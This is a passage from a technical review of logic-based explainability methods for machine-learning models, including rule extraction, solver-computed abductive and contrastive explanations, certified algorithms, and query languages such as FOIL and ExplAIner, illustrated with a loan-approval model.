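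It is difficult to get training to end with such weights. Leandro compared three methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. Two always produced whole-number weights, but their neurons did not always correspond to a logical operation, so reading them could require approximation. According to Leandro, only one formula in the experiments was fully exact. It came from the third method, on the artificial problem MONK-3, and assigns a figure to a class if it has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was right in 97.2 percent of test cases. Over ten runs, the same method averaged 71.4 percent on this problem, and no method averaged higher on any dataset.

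Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 features and was right for 85 percent of test patients. This formula also appears to be exact by the paper's definition. But the method that produced it reportedly scored 60.0 percent on this dataset in all ten runs, so the 85 percent result must come from another run. The approach can yield a short formula that a doctor could check by hand, but it does not yet do so reliably.

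### Changing the original model

All the exact matches in this section depend on restricting the network before or during training. If a bank already uses an ordinary network, it could train a restricted one and extract sound rules from that. The rules would explain only the restricted network, so they would be of little help to an applicant whom the ordinary network refused. To give exact reasons for its decisions, the bank would have to make them with the restricted network.

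Whether it is acceptable to rule out negative weights depends largely on how often new information should overturn a conclusion. The restriction did not hurt performance on several benchmarks, but it would matter in lending, because a record of a past default could never count against an applicant. The bank could store "no default" as a fact that counts in the applicant's favor, similar to the partner features that Blum and colleagues used for Horn rules, but someone would have to delete that fact whenever a customer defaulted. Researchers can also extend the rule language instead of simplifying the network. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2024), in *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation*, match a broad family of networks to Datalog programs that can contain "not".

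The objection by Delgrande and colleagues that an accurate surrogate might as well replace the original applies differently to exact rules, because replacing a network with an equivalent set of rules changes no decision. The network is still useful because it can learn from examples and is compact, while the full set of rules may be far too long to write out. People can still use individual rules to justify a prediction or to look for mistakes such as the rule about publications. An equivalent set of rules would also allow formal proofs about everything the network does, which *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* describes as often difficult for a learned model.

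## Explanations computed by a solver, and a machine-checked proof of the method

The Oxford group had to restrict the network to obtain Datalog rules that hold on every dataset. Researchers in another line of work leave the trained model unchanged and prove only which features of a single input are enough to guarantee the model's output. They write the model as a set of constraints and construct the proof with a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy such a set.

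*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this work to two research teams that began independently in 2018 and 2019. They wanted an alternative to popular explanation tools, whose results can be logically wrong. One explanation from such a tool fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one.

### A network written as constraints

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum *a* of its inputs and outputs *y* = max(0, *a*). A common type of solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The maximum is not linear, so the encoding adds a switch *z* that is either 0 or 1. If *a* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four constraints describe the neuron:

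- y ≥ a
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ uz

When *z* is 1, the first and third constraints force *y* to equal *a*, and the second then requires *a* to be at least 0. When *z* is 0, the second and fourth force *y* to be 0, and the first then requires *a* to be at most 0. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this encoding for whole networks, with one switch per hidden neuron.

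A single neuron with *a* = 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 can represent the lending model from the first section if the bank approves whenever *y* is at least 1. The bounds are *l* = −2 and *u* = 2. For an applicant with a steady income and a guarantor, *a* is 1. Setting *z* to 0 would require *y* to be both at most 0 and at least 1, so *z* must be 1. Then *y* is 1, and the bank approves. For an applicant with only a steady income, *a* and *y* are both 0, and the bank refuses.

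Inputs and an output satisfy the constraints exactly when the network computes that output from those inputs, so the constraints are a sound and complete surrogate for the model. The constraints for a large network are unreadable, but only the solver has to process them. People read only the explanation of a single decision, which may be short. This avoids much of the conflict between exactness and readability behind the Dagstuhl doubt, but it means explaining decisions one at a time.

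According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), researchers can instead write decision lists and majority-vote random forests in propositional logic, where every variable is true or false. Solvers for this logic, known as SAT solvers, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a model κ gives the output κ(v) for an input v. An abductive explanation, the kind introduced in the first section, answers the question "why?". Formally, it is a set X of features such that

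for every input x, if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v),

and removing any feature from X would destroy this guarantee. An abductive explanation is "smallest" only in the sense that it has no spare features. Another explanation of the same decision may be shorter.

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why not something else?". It is a set Y of features such that

for some input x, x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

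and again no feature in Y is spare. In other words, changing the features in Y can change the output. If the output is a number, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

The applicant (1, 1, 1) has a steady income (x1), a home (x2) and a guarantor (x3). The approval has two abductive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. It also has two contrastive explanations, {x1} and {x2, x3}, because losing the income alone would lead to a refusal, and so would losing both the home and the guarantor.

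A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The two lists determine each other because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. If a set of features missed some contrastive explanation, the output could change while every feature in the set stayed fixed, so the set would not guarantee the output. Here, every abductive explanation must contain x1 and at least one of x2 and x3.

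### The deletion algorithm

A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input that agrees with all the features still fixed but gets a different output.
3. If the solver finds such an input, fix the feature again. If it proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

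The table shows three runs for the applicant (1, 1, 1). Two use the original model with the features in different orders, and the third uses the surrogate "x1", which approves everyone with a steady income.

| Query | Original model, order x1, x2, x3 | Original model, order x1, x3, x2 | Surrogate "x1", order x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free x1: (0, 1, 1) is refused, so keep x1 | Free x1: (0, 1, 1) is refused, so keep x1 | Free x1: (0, 1, 1) is refused, so keep x1 |
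| 2 | Free x2: always approved, so drop x2 | Free x3: always approved, so drop x3 | Free x2: always approved, so drop x2 |
| 3 | Free x3: (1, 0, 0) is refused, so keep x3 | Free x2: (1, 0, 0) is refused, so keep x2 | Free x3: always approved, so drop x3 |
| Result | {x1, x3} | {x1, x2} | {x1} |

Both results for the original model are correct, but an applicant who sees only the first might think the guarantor was essential, when the home would have been enough. Researchers therefore distinguish *necessary* features, which appear in every abductive explanation, from *relevant* ones, which appear in at least one. Here, all three features are relevant, but only the income is necessary.

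The idea of relevance can also expose problems in tools that score features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, examine SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values. In one of their examples, a model outputs 1 whenever its first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs −0.5 if the second feature is 0 and 1.5 if the second feature is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, yet its exact SHAP score is 0, while the irrelevant second feature scores 0.25. Learning that the first feature is 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already known to be 1, and the two effects cancel out. The scores correctly describe shifts in the average output, but they mislead a reader who takes them to show which features the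 decision depends on.

### A correct proof about the wrong model

In the third run in the table, the solver correctly proves that a steady income guarantees approval by the surrogate "x1". But the original model refuses the applicant (1, 0, 0), who has a steady income, so the explanation is false for the model that makes the decisions. CRIL, the French laboratory that develops the explanation tool PyXAI, describes such failures as pairs of inputs that share an explanation but get different predictions. Here the pair is (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

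In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva notes that some researchers compute formal explanations through surrogates, and that it is unclear how rigorous those explanations are for the original model. Soundness settles part of the question. If a surrogate is sound for approval, any set of features that guarantees its approval also guarantees the original's. The surrogate "x1 ∧ x3" is sound, so its explanation {x1, x3} is correct for the original. A sound surrogate's explanations may still include unnecessary features. For example, a surrogate that approved only applicants with all three features would produce {x1, x2, x3}.

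Contrastive explanations of an approval depend on completeness instead. If a surrogate is complete for approval, the original refuses everyone the surrogate refuses, so any change that reverses the surrogate's approval also reverses the original's. The surrogate "x1" is complete, and its contrastive explanation {x1} is correct. The surrogate "x1 ∧ x3" is not complete, and it wrongly implies that the applicant (1, 1, 1) would be refused the loan without the guarantor. A high fidelity score does not guarantee that either kind of explanation is correct.

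Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, build surrogates whose abductive explanations are guaranteed to hold for the original network. They merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, the original network must make the same prediction.

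In their simplified example, a network with three inputs gives its two classes the scores 15 and 46. With the second and third inputs fixed, the smaller network's score ranges are 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, so those two inputs guarantee the second class. With only the third fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap and so don't show whether the third input is enough by itself. The method then looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the original changes its prediction, the feature that was left free has to stay in the explanation. If not, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, splitting narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third input is enough.

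### What exact reasoning costs

Every query in the deletion algorithm checks a rule, for example that the model approves anyone with a steady income and a guarantor. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that checking rules against ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A false rule has a short refutation, a list of which neurons are active for some input that breaks it. Once the active neurons are fixed, checking that such an input exists means solving a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and confirming a true rule may require ruling out all of them.

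The same paper proves that no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. Wherever the output slopes, one can alter the network slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. However, a finite set of rules can describe yes-or-no decisions exactly, though the set may be enormous.

Some models, such as decision trees, are much easier to explain, because algorithms can find one abductive explanation in polynomial time. These explanations are useful even though people can read a tree directly, because a path may contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree for the lending model tests home ownership first. The path for a home-owner without a steady income is "home, no income, refuse", although the lack of income alone is enough for a refusal. The trees that Trepan extracts can also have this redundancy.

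Neural networks remain difficult, so Gomes and colleagues try to avoid calling the solver by first computing a rough range for every neuron. In their example, x1 lies between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden neuron computes x1 + x2 and the other max(0, x1 − x2). The first class's score is the sum of the two, and the second class's score is their difference. The input (0.7, 0.2) gets scores of 1.4 and 0.4. If only x2 varies, the scores range from 1.1 to 1.7 and from 0.4 to 1.0, so the first class always scores higher and x2 can be dropped without the solver. If only x1 varies, the ranges overlap and the solver has to check whether x1 can be dropped, but it can use the new ranges to simplify its constraints.

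The tested networks had three to eight layers, each with 3 to 16 neurons. The times below are averages per explanation, calculated from the published totals.

| Data (number of features) | Network | Solver for every feature | Ranges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 3 layers of 3 | 0.06 s | 0.08 s |
| Sonar (60) | 8 layers of 12 | 7.7 s | 2.8 s |
| Digits (64) | 6 layers of 12 | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
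| MNIST (784) | 4 layers of 8 | 73 s | 122 s |
| MNIST (784) | 6 layers of 8 | 459 s | 126 s |

The method cut the time by up to 89 percent but was slower for several of the smaller networks. For the larger MNIST network in the table, the total solver time for 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. The whole process still took 2,513 seconds, nearly all of it outside the solver. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) instead divides the range of a feature into parts, within which the network becomes simpler. This reduced explanation time by up to about 40 percent for deeper networks, but often gave no benefit for small ones.

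Bassan and colleagues worked with image classifiers and made the task easier by letting the free pixels vary only within a limited distance of their original values. They compared their explanations with those of two heuristic tools, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient features by sampling. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient and the average time per image, for 100 images from each dataset.

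| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Proof on the original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Proof using smaller networks | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The heuristic explanations were therefore sufficient at most 25 percent of the time, so a reader who takes an Anchors explanation as a guarantee will usually be wrong. The test is strict, because a single counterexample counts as failure, while Anchors and SIS aim only for features that are nearly sufficient. Someone who wants a rough idea of what influenced a prediction may reasonably prefer an answer in half a second to a proof that takes almost three hours for one traffic sign.

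A compromise that takes less computation is to require the guarantee only on a chosen sample of inputs. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one abductive explanation of this kind and proves that all the contrastive ones can also be found in polynomial time. No solver has to reason about the model, because the sample already contains its outputs. However, if the sample has no applicant with only a steady income, {x1} counts as a correct explanation of the loan. The rules by Liartis and colleagues had the same limitation.

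### An algorithm with a machine-checked proof

Marques-Silva states in the abstract of *Trustable Explainable AI*, a 2026 talk, that logic-based methods guarantee the rigour of the explanations they compute. That guarantee depends on the software implementing the mathematics correctly. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, a logic-based tool. CRIL has published code for three of their examples, one about how the tool breaks ties and two about contrastive explanations for ensembles of trees. One way to exclude such bugs is to prove that the program is correct and have a computer check the proof. Researchers have done this for *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class.

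Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, illustrate their algorithm with a model that grades students. It takes marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), and computes the score

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R).

A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. Anything lower earns an F. A student with the marks (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A.

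To explain the grade, the algorithm tracks two imaginary students, who both start with the real student's marks. To test whether a mark can be freed, it gives one of them a 0 and the other a 10. If both still get the same grade, the mark stays free, because the model is monotonic and any student whose marks lie between theirs must get that grade too. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the original mark for both.

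| Mark freed | Lower student | Grade | Upper student | Grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | drop |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | drop |

The abductive explanation is full marks in the quiz and the exam. The algorithm ran the classifier only eight times, twice per feature, and did not need its formula. A similar procedure finds a contrastive explanation by starting with all the marks free and fixing them one at a time.

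To list every explanation, Marques-Silva and colleagues add a SAT solver, which proposes sets of marks to free and skips any that would lead to an explanation already found. For this student, it finds the abductive explanation {quiz, exam} and the contrastive explanations {quiz} and {exam}, and proves there are no others. The researchers used the full list to check explanations from Anchors, which were false for some possible input in 64.1 percent of 39 cases from a bankruptcy dataset and 18.8 percent of 69 cases from a diabetes dataset. On the bankruptcy data, Anchors also ran the classifier an average of 1,217 times, compared with 24 for their method.

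The algorithm is correct for two reasons. It frees a mark only when the two imaginary students still have the same grade, so the marks that stay fixed are sufficient. If it keeps a mark, freeing that mark would have allowed a different grade, and freeing more marks later cannot remove that possibility, so every mark in the final explanation is needed.

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) proved the algorithms correct using Coq, a *proof assistant*, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The proof covers every monotonic classifier, whatever its features or classes. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call *stable* classifiers. The extension is plausible because the argument uses monotonicity only to conclude that any input between two inputs of the same class also has that class.

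*Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* used Coq to extract a working program from the proofs, so no programmer had to translate the proved algorithm by hand. It reports that measurements of this program showed the approach scales. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) extended certification to listing explanations, again for monotonic classifiers. Listing them is important because a single explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the features.

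### What the proof leaves open

The proof guarantees that the certified program meets its specification, which consists of the definition of an explanation and the assumptions about the classifier. It does not show that a particular classifier is monotonic. In one experiment, Marques-Silva and colleagues used COMET, a tool that adds a monotonic "envelope" to a neural network and so can change its predictions. The explanations apply to the network with its envelope and could be false for the network alone.

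When a method writes a network as constraints, small details of the encoding can change the explanation. In the example by Gomes and colleagues, the first class never scores lower than the second, but the two scores are equal whenever x1 is not greater than x2. The encoding requires the predicted class to score strictly higher, which makes {x1} the explanation for the input (0.7, 0.2). If the deployed program gives ties to the first class, it predicts that class for every input, and the correct explanation is that no feature matters.

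Rounding can cause similar problems, because the constraints treat numbers as exact while computers usually round them. The student's homework was irrelevant only because full marks in the quiz and exam give a score of exactly 9 without it. If rounding made that score slightly lower, a student with no marks for homework would get a B.

Another choice is which inputs the guarantee should cover. The standard definition includes every combination of feature values, even impossible ones. Suppose the bank accepts guarantors only for applicants with a steady income. Everyone with a guarantor then has an income and gets the loan. If the solver ignores impossible applicants, {x3} becomes an abductive explanation for the applicant (1, 1, 1). It is shorter than {x1, x3} and just as reliable for real applicants, but it omits income, on which the model's decision depends. An auditor studying the model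 would probably want the longer explanation, while the applicant might prefer the shorter one.

Marques-Silva's 2024 survey describes a way to infer such restrictions from data. An inferred restriction can be wrong, and the guarantee then fails for anyone who violates it. Bassan and colleagues also choose which inputs count when they limit how far free pixels can change. If that limit is very small, a few fixed pixels may be enough to guarantee the prediction, but the guarantee then covers only images that look almost the same as the original.

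Even a correct explanation of the right model may not be what a person needs. Bassan and colleagues computed explanations for images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. These explanations contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, and few people could learn much from a list that long. *Probabilistic* explanations are often shorter because they allow a small chance that the prediction changes, but they give up the certainty that made the proof worth computing. Bassan and colleagues note that researchers usually judge these explanations by their size and computing time, neither of which measures whether people understand them.

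The definition also uses the exact values in the input. If a loan depends on income, the explanation may be that the income is 5,000, even though any income above 3,000 would have had the same effect. *Inflated* explanations instead replace single values with the widest ranges that preserve the guarantee.

Contrastive explanations have a related weakness, since they identify features that could change the output but not the direction of the change. For example, a student with a B who asks why the grade was not something else probably wants to know how to get an A, but the answer {exam} may be correct because a zero in the exam would have lowered the grade.

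## FOIL and ExplAIner: query languages for asking a model why

The methods in the previous section use a different algorithm for each kind of explanation. Someone with a new question, such as whether the bank refused two applicants for the same reason, would have to design another algorithm. Database users avoid this problem by describing the records they want in a query language, and general software works out how to find them. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes querying machine-learning models in the same way. In its language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), the user states the conditions an answer must satisfy, and a general engine does the search.

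### Questions about incomplete applicants

FOIL works with *partial instances*, which are inputs that may have blanks, written ⊥. The lending model from the first section approves applicants with a steady income and either a home or a guarantor. For this model, (1, ⊥, 1) describes someone with a steady income and a guarantor who may or may not own a home. The *completions* of a partial instance are all the inputs you can get by filling in its blanks, here (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

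Two predicates connect a partial instance y to the model. AllPos(y) is true if the model classifies every completion of y as positive, and AllNeg(y) is true if it classifies every completion as negative.

| Partial instance | What the model does with the completions | AllPos | AllNeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, ⊥, 1) | approves both | true | false |
| (1, ⊥, ⊥) | approves three, refuses (1, 0, 0) | false | false |
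| (0, ⊥, ⊥) | refuses all four | false | true |

FOIL can also compare partial instances. The expression y ⊆ x means that x has the same value as y wherever y is not blank, and y ⊂ x means that, in addition, y has more blanks. If Full(x) means that x has no blanks, the abductive explanations of the previous section take two lines:

E(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (AllPos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (AllNeg(x) → AllNeg(y))

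AXp(x, y) = E(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬E(x, z))

E(x, y) means that x is an applicant with no blank features, y lists some or all of x's features, and everyone who shares those features gets the same decision as x. AXp(x, y) adds that blanking any more of y's features would break this guarantee. For the applicant x = (1, 1, 1), both y = (1, 1, 1) and y = (1, ⊥, 1) satisfy E, but only y = (1, ⊥, 1) satisfies AXp. Like a statement in a knowledge base, the formula contains no instructions for finding y.

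Users can define other questions with the same few symbols, such as whether a bank's model would ever give a loan to a married person without children. They can also ask whether a decision is biased in the simple sense that changing only protected features, such as gender, would reverse it. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a classifier that accepts employed applicants who are male or own property. It rejects Alice, who has a job and rents her home, but would accept a man in the same situation, so its decision about her is biased in this sense.

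Liu and Lorini instead use a modal logic, a logic of necessity and possibility. Its main operator expresses that something stays true when certain features keep their values and the others change. Their models can leave out inputs that cannot occur, whereas FOIL considers every combination of values.

### What FOIL can and cannot do

Three yes-or-no features give 27 partial instances, but 30 features give more than 200 trillion. An engine therefore cannot answer queries by checking every partial instance and has to exploit the structure of the model.

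Arenas and colleagues built a prototype for decision trees in 2021. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, they ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with 10 to 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. The average query took 0.213 seconds, and none took more than 2.5 seconds. They also wrote 20 queries in a friendlier language, similar to the database language SQL, about a model of students' grades. On trees with up to 400 leaves, natural queries took less than a second. This version accepts numbers and converts them to intervals. If a tree compares age with 16 and 24 and the query mentions 18, four intervals are enough for age.

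These results do not extend to all of FOIL. The prototype's algorithm handles queries that use only "there is" or only "for every", which are provably easy on decision trees. Mixing the two can make a query NP-hard. One such query is whether an applicant with missing features could be completed so that the model approves them and would still approve them no matter which single feature changed. No applicant in the lending model meets this condition, because losing the income always leads to a refusal.

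In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove two more serious limits of FOIL. One is that no single FOIL formula defines the shortest, or *minimum*, explanations for every decision tree. For example, the refusal of (0, 0, 0) has two abductive explanations, (0, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, 0, 0). Neither contains an unnecessary feature, but only the first, the lack of income, is a minimum explanation, because it uses one feature and the other uses two.

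The proof uses a model that approves anyone who has all the features in group A or all those in group B. For a person who has every feature, each group is an abductive explanation. If the groups are the same size, both explanations are minimum, but if B has one more feature than A, only A is. FOIL can compare partial instances only by whether one contains the other, and each formula can make only a limited number of these comparisons. Once the groups are large enough, the formula cannot detect the extra feature.

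The other limit is that some FOIL queries are too hard to evaluate. The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of classes of problems that starts with NP and probably gets harder at every level. For each level, there is a fixed FOIL query at least as hard as every problem in that level, even on decision trees. These queries resemble a game in which two players take turns filling in groups of features, and the question is whether the first player can always force an approval. More turns move the query up the hierarchy. A SAT solver is good at finding one input that meets some conditions, but computer scientists believe that even a polynomial number of calls to it cannot settle the longer games. FOIL therefore allows questions that no practical engine could answer, even though it cannot express a basic one.

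### ExplAIner's three layers

ExplAIner, the language that the 2026 paper introduces, adds a comparison of how many features two partial instances have filled in. To define a minimum explanation, the user replaces "z ⊂ y" in the formula above with "z has fewer filled-in features than y". The language also restricts how users can build formulas, in three layers:

1. The *atomic layer* describes partial instances without mentioning the model. A program can check these formulas quickly by counting. With two partial instances, for example, each feature shows one of nine combinations of 0, 1 and ⊥, and only the number of features showing each combination matters.
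2. The *quantified layer* adds AllPos and AllNeg. Users can write "there is a partial instance such that", but "for every" may cover only single feature values, of which there are at most two per feature. A solver can answer such a query in one call by searching for the partial instance.
3. The top layer joins queries from the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not".

A fixed query therefore needs a fixed number of solver calls. To check that (0, ⊥, ⊥) is a minimum explanation of the refusal, the engine first confirms that AllNeg holds for it, which requires no search. It then calls the solver once to look for an explanation with fewer features, and accepts (0, ⊥, ⊥) if the solver proves that none exists. A model with 1,000 features would need the same number of calls, although the call could take much longer.

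ExplAIner has a formula for each of the questions in this table, which the lending model answers as follows.

| Question about the refusal of (0, 0, 0) | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the minimum explanation? | No income: (0, ⊥, ⊥) |
| What is the smallest change that leads to approval? | Two features: (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) |
| What is the largest change that still leads to refusal? | Two features: (0, 1, 1) |
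| Which features are in every abductive explanation? | None |
| Which features are in at least one? | All three |

The guarantee about solver calls applies only to types of model for which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to evaluate. Decision trees qualify, but neural networks generally do not, because evaluating AllPos means checking a rule, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

### From checking an explanation to finding one

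ExplAIner is designed for checking a proposed explanation, but an applicant usually wants the engine to find one. For some ExplAIner queries, this would take more than a polynomial number of solver calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy has fewer distinct levels than researchers believe. Arenas and colleagues therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, in which a query has the form

min[condition, order].

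The condition comes from the quantified layer, and the order that defines which answers are better comes from the atomic layer. The engine uses the solver to check whether any answer exists and, if so, builds one feature by feature, with at most two solver calls per feature. It then searches for a better answer and repeats this until none exists. The researchers prove that the number of improvements grows only polynomially with the number of features.

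To explain the refusal of (0, 0, 0), the engine might start with that instance and improve it to (⊥, 0, 0). It stops there if the order is containment, because neither remaining feature can be dropped, but continues to (0, ⊥, ⊥) if the order counts features.

Users can also combine conditions. They can ask for an explanation that two applicants share, such as (1, ⊥, 1) for the approvals of (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). They can also ask for a second explanation that does not contain the first. If the first explanation for the applicant (1, 1, 1) is (1, ⊥, 1), the second would be (1, 1, ⊥).

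The 2026 paper contains proofs but no experiments, so the speed of an engine for these languages is unknown. The languages cover only models with yes-or-no features and two possible outputs. The open problems listed in the paper include extending the languages beyond such models and reusing work shared by several queries, as database software does.

### Compiling a model into a circuit

One way to make a difficult model easy to query is to *compile* it, which means translating it once into an equivalent form that allows many questions to be answered quickly. A common choice is a *d-DNNF*, a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates in which "not" applies only to single features, the inputs of an "and" gate never share a feature, and at most one input of an "or" gate can be true at a time.

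The formula x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) for the lending model breaks the last condition, because an applicant can have both a home and a guarantor. An equivalent formula that meets all three is

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3)).

A program can now count approved applicants in a single pass by adding at each "or" and multiplying at each "and". If an applicant has an income and nothing else is known, two approved completions have a home (with and without a guarantor) and one does not. Only three of the four completions are approved, so AllPos(1, ⊥, ⊥) is false. For (1, ⊥, 1), the count is one plus one, so both completions are approved and AllPos is true. The same pass on the original formula would count applicants with both a home and a guarantor twice.

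Another form is the *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), which resembles a decision tree but lets branches merge and tests features in the same order on every path. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2021 that any fixed FOIL query takes only polynomial time on OBDDs if every path tests every feature and the number of nodes that test any one feature stays below a fixed limit.

Compilation can produce an enormous result. Some small decision trees have no small equivalent OBDD, and the reverse is also true. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) reports that a method from 2003 can turn even a single neuron that compares a weighted sum of n inputs with a threshold into an OBDD whose size is on the order of 2^(n/2). That is about a thousand for 20 inputs and about a quadrillion for 100.

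Researchers have nevertheless compiled entire networks, mainly *binary neural networks*, in which each neuron outputs one of two values. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) turns each neuron into a circuit and connects the circuits the way the neurons are connected. The combined circuit is equivalent to the network but may still be hard to query. A program therefore converts each gate, working from the inputs to the output, into a *sentential decision diagram*, a form that allows efficient explanation and verification. Each conversion step takes polynomial time, but the diagram can grow at every step.

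Another approach uses Angluin's algorithm to learn a theory in the form of an OBDD. Blum and colleagues had to use random samples in place of equivalence questions, which a language model cannot answer. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* reports that, for a binary network, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) wrote the network and the proposed diagram as logical formulas and had a SAT solver check whether they were equivalent. If the solver confirms this, the diagram is a sound and complete surrogate for the network. The 2023 paper's survey of related work describes these earlier methods as practical only for small networks.

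Compilation is most useful to someone with many questions, such as an auditor, because it happens only once. For a few questions, querying the network directly may be better. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up direct queries by building the network's constraints into a SAT solver. It notes that methods based on ranges of values can verify much larger networks, but that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly reached false conclusions.

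### REASONX: queries with background knowledge

FOIL and ExplAIner have no built-in place for background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody gets younger. REASONX, the tool from the first section that turns decision trees into linear inequalities, lets users add such facts. State and colleagues designed its queries as combinations of a few operations. Suppose a tree refuses a loan when the sum of two scores, a and b, is below 5. An applicant with a = 2 and b = 2 wants to know how to get the loan without changing a. REASONX can answer as follows:

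1. It collects the paths in the tree that lead to each outcome. This gives a + b < 5 for the applicant and a′ + b′ ≥ 5 for a successful version of the applicant.
2. The user adds the constraints a = 2, b = 2 and a′ = a.
3. REASONX combines the paths with the user's constraints and discards any combination that no numbers can satisfy.
4. It removes the original applicant's scores from the result, which leaves a′ = 2 and b′ ≥ 3.
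5. If the user wants the smallest change, it also minimises the distance between the two versions, which gives b′ = 3.

Every operation returns a set of linear constraints, so the user can use the answer to one query in the next. The engine uses *constraint logic programming*, which combines logical rules with a solver for numerical constraints. Each operation has a short rule that closely follows its mathematical definition. According to State and colleagues, this makes it easier to see that the program implements the definitions correctly.

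The researchers compared REASONX with DiCE and Anchors on 100 people from the Adult Income data, using a global surrogate tree at most three questions deep. DiCE looks for similar people who would get a different prediction. In the comparison shown here, race and sex had to stay the same, and DiCE returned five examples per person, of which only the closest counted. For the comparison with Anchors, the researchers asked both tools for rules that explain a prediction with at least 95 percent confidence. Coverage is the share of people to whom a rule applies.

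| Task | Tool | People with an answer | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction | DiCE | 100% | distance 0.532 | 1.68 s |
| | REASONX | 96% | distance 0.067 | 0.05 s |
| Explain the prediction | Anchors | 100% | precision 93.0%, coverage 17.4% | 0.303 s |
| | REASONX | 70% | precision 97.9%, coverage 69.4% | 0.009 s |

REASONX was much faster than Anchors, partly because it reads its answers from an existing tree and the times exclude preparation. Its rules were also more precise and more general, but those results cover only the 70 percent of people for whom it found a rule. The other 30 percent include people for whom the tree's confidence was too low, so Anchors had to explain harder cases.

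The shorter distances are also less impressive than they look, because REASONX measures the distance to the point where the tree changes its prediction, and the original model may change its prediction somewhere else. The main comparison does not show how often the suggested changes would have worked on the original model. REASONX can check this, however. If the suggestion is a single point, it runs the original model once. If the suggestion is a range of values, it can test 10,000 random points in the range, provided that the range is bounded and all the categories are fixed. For one rule in the paper's examples, the original model gave the expected prediction at 99.82 percent of the points.

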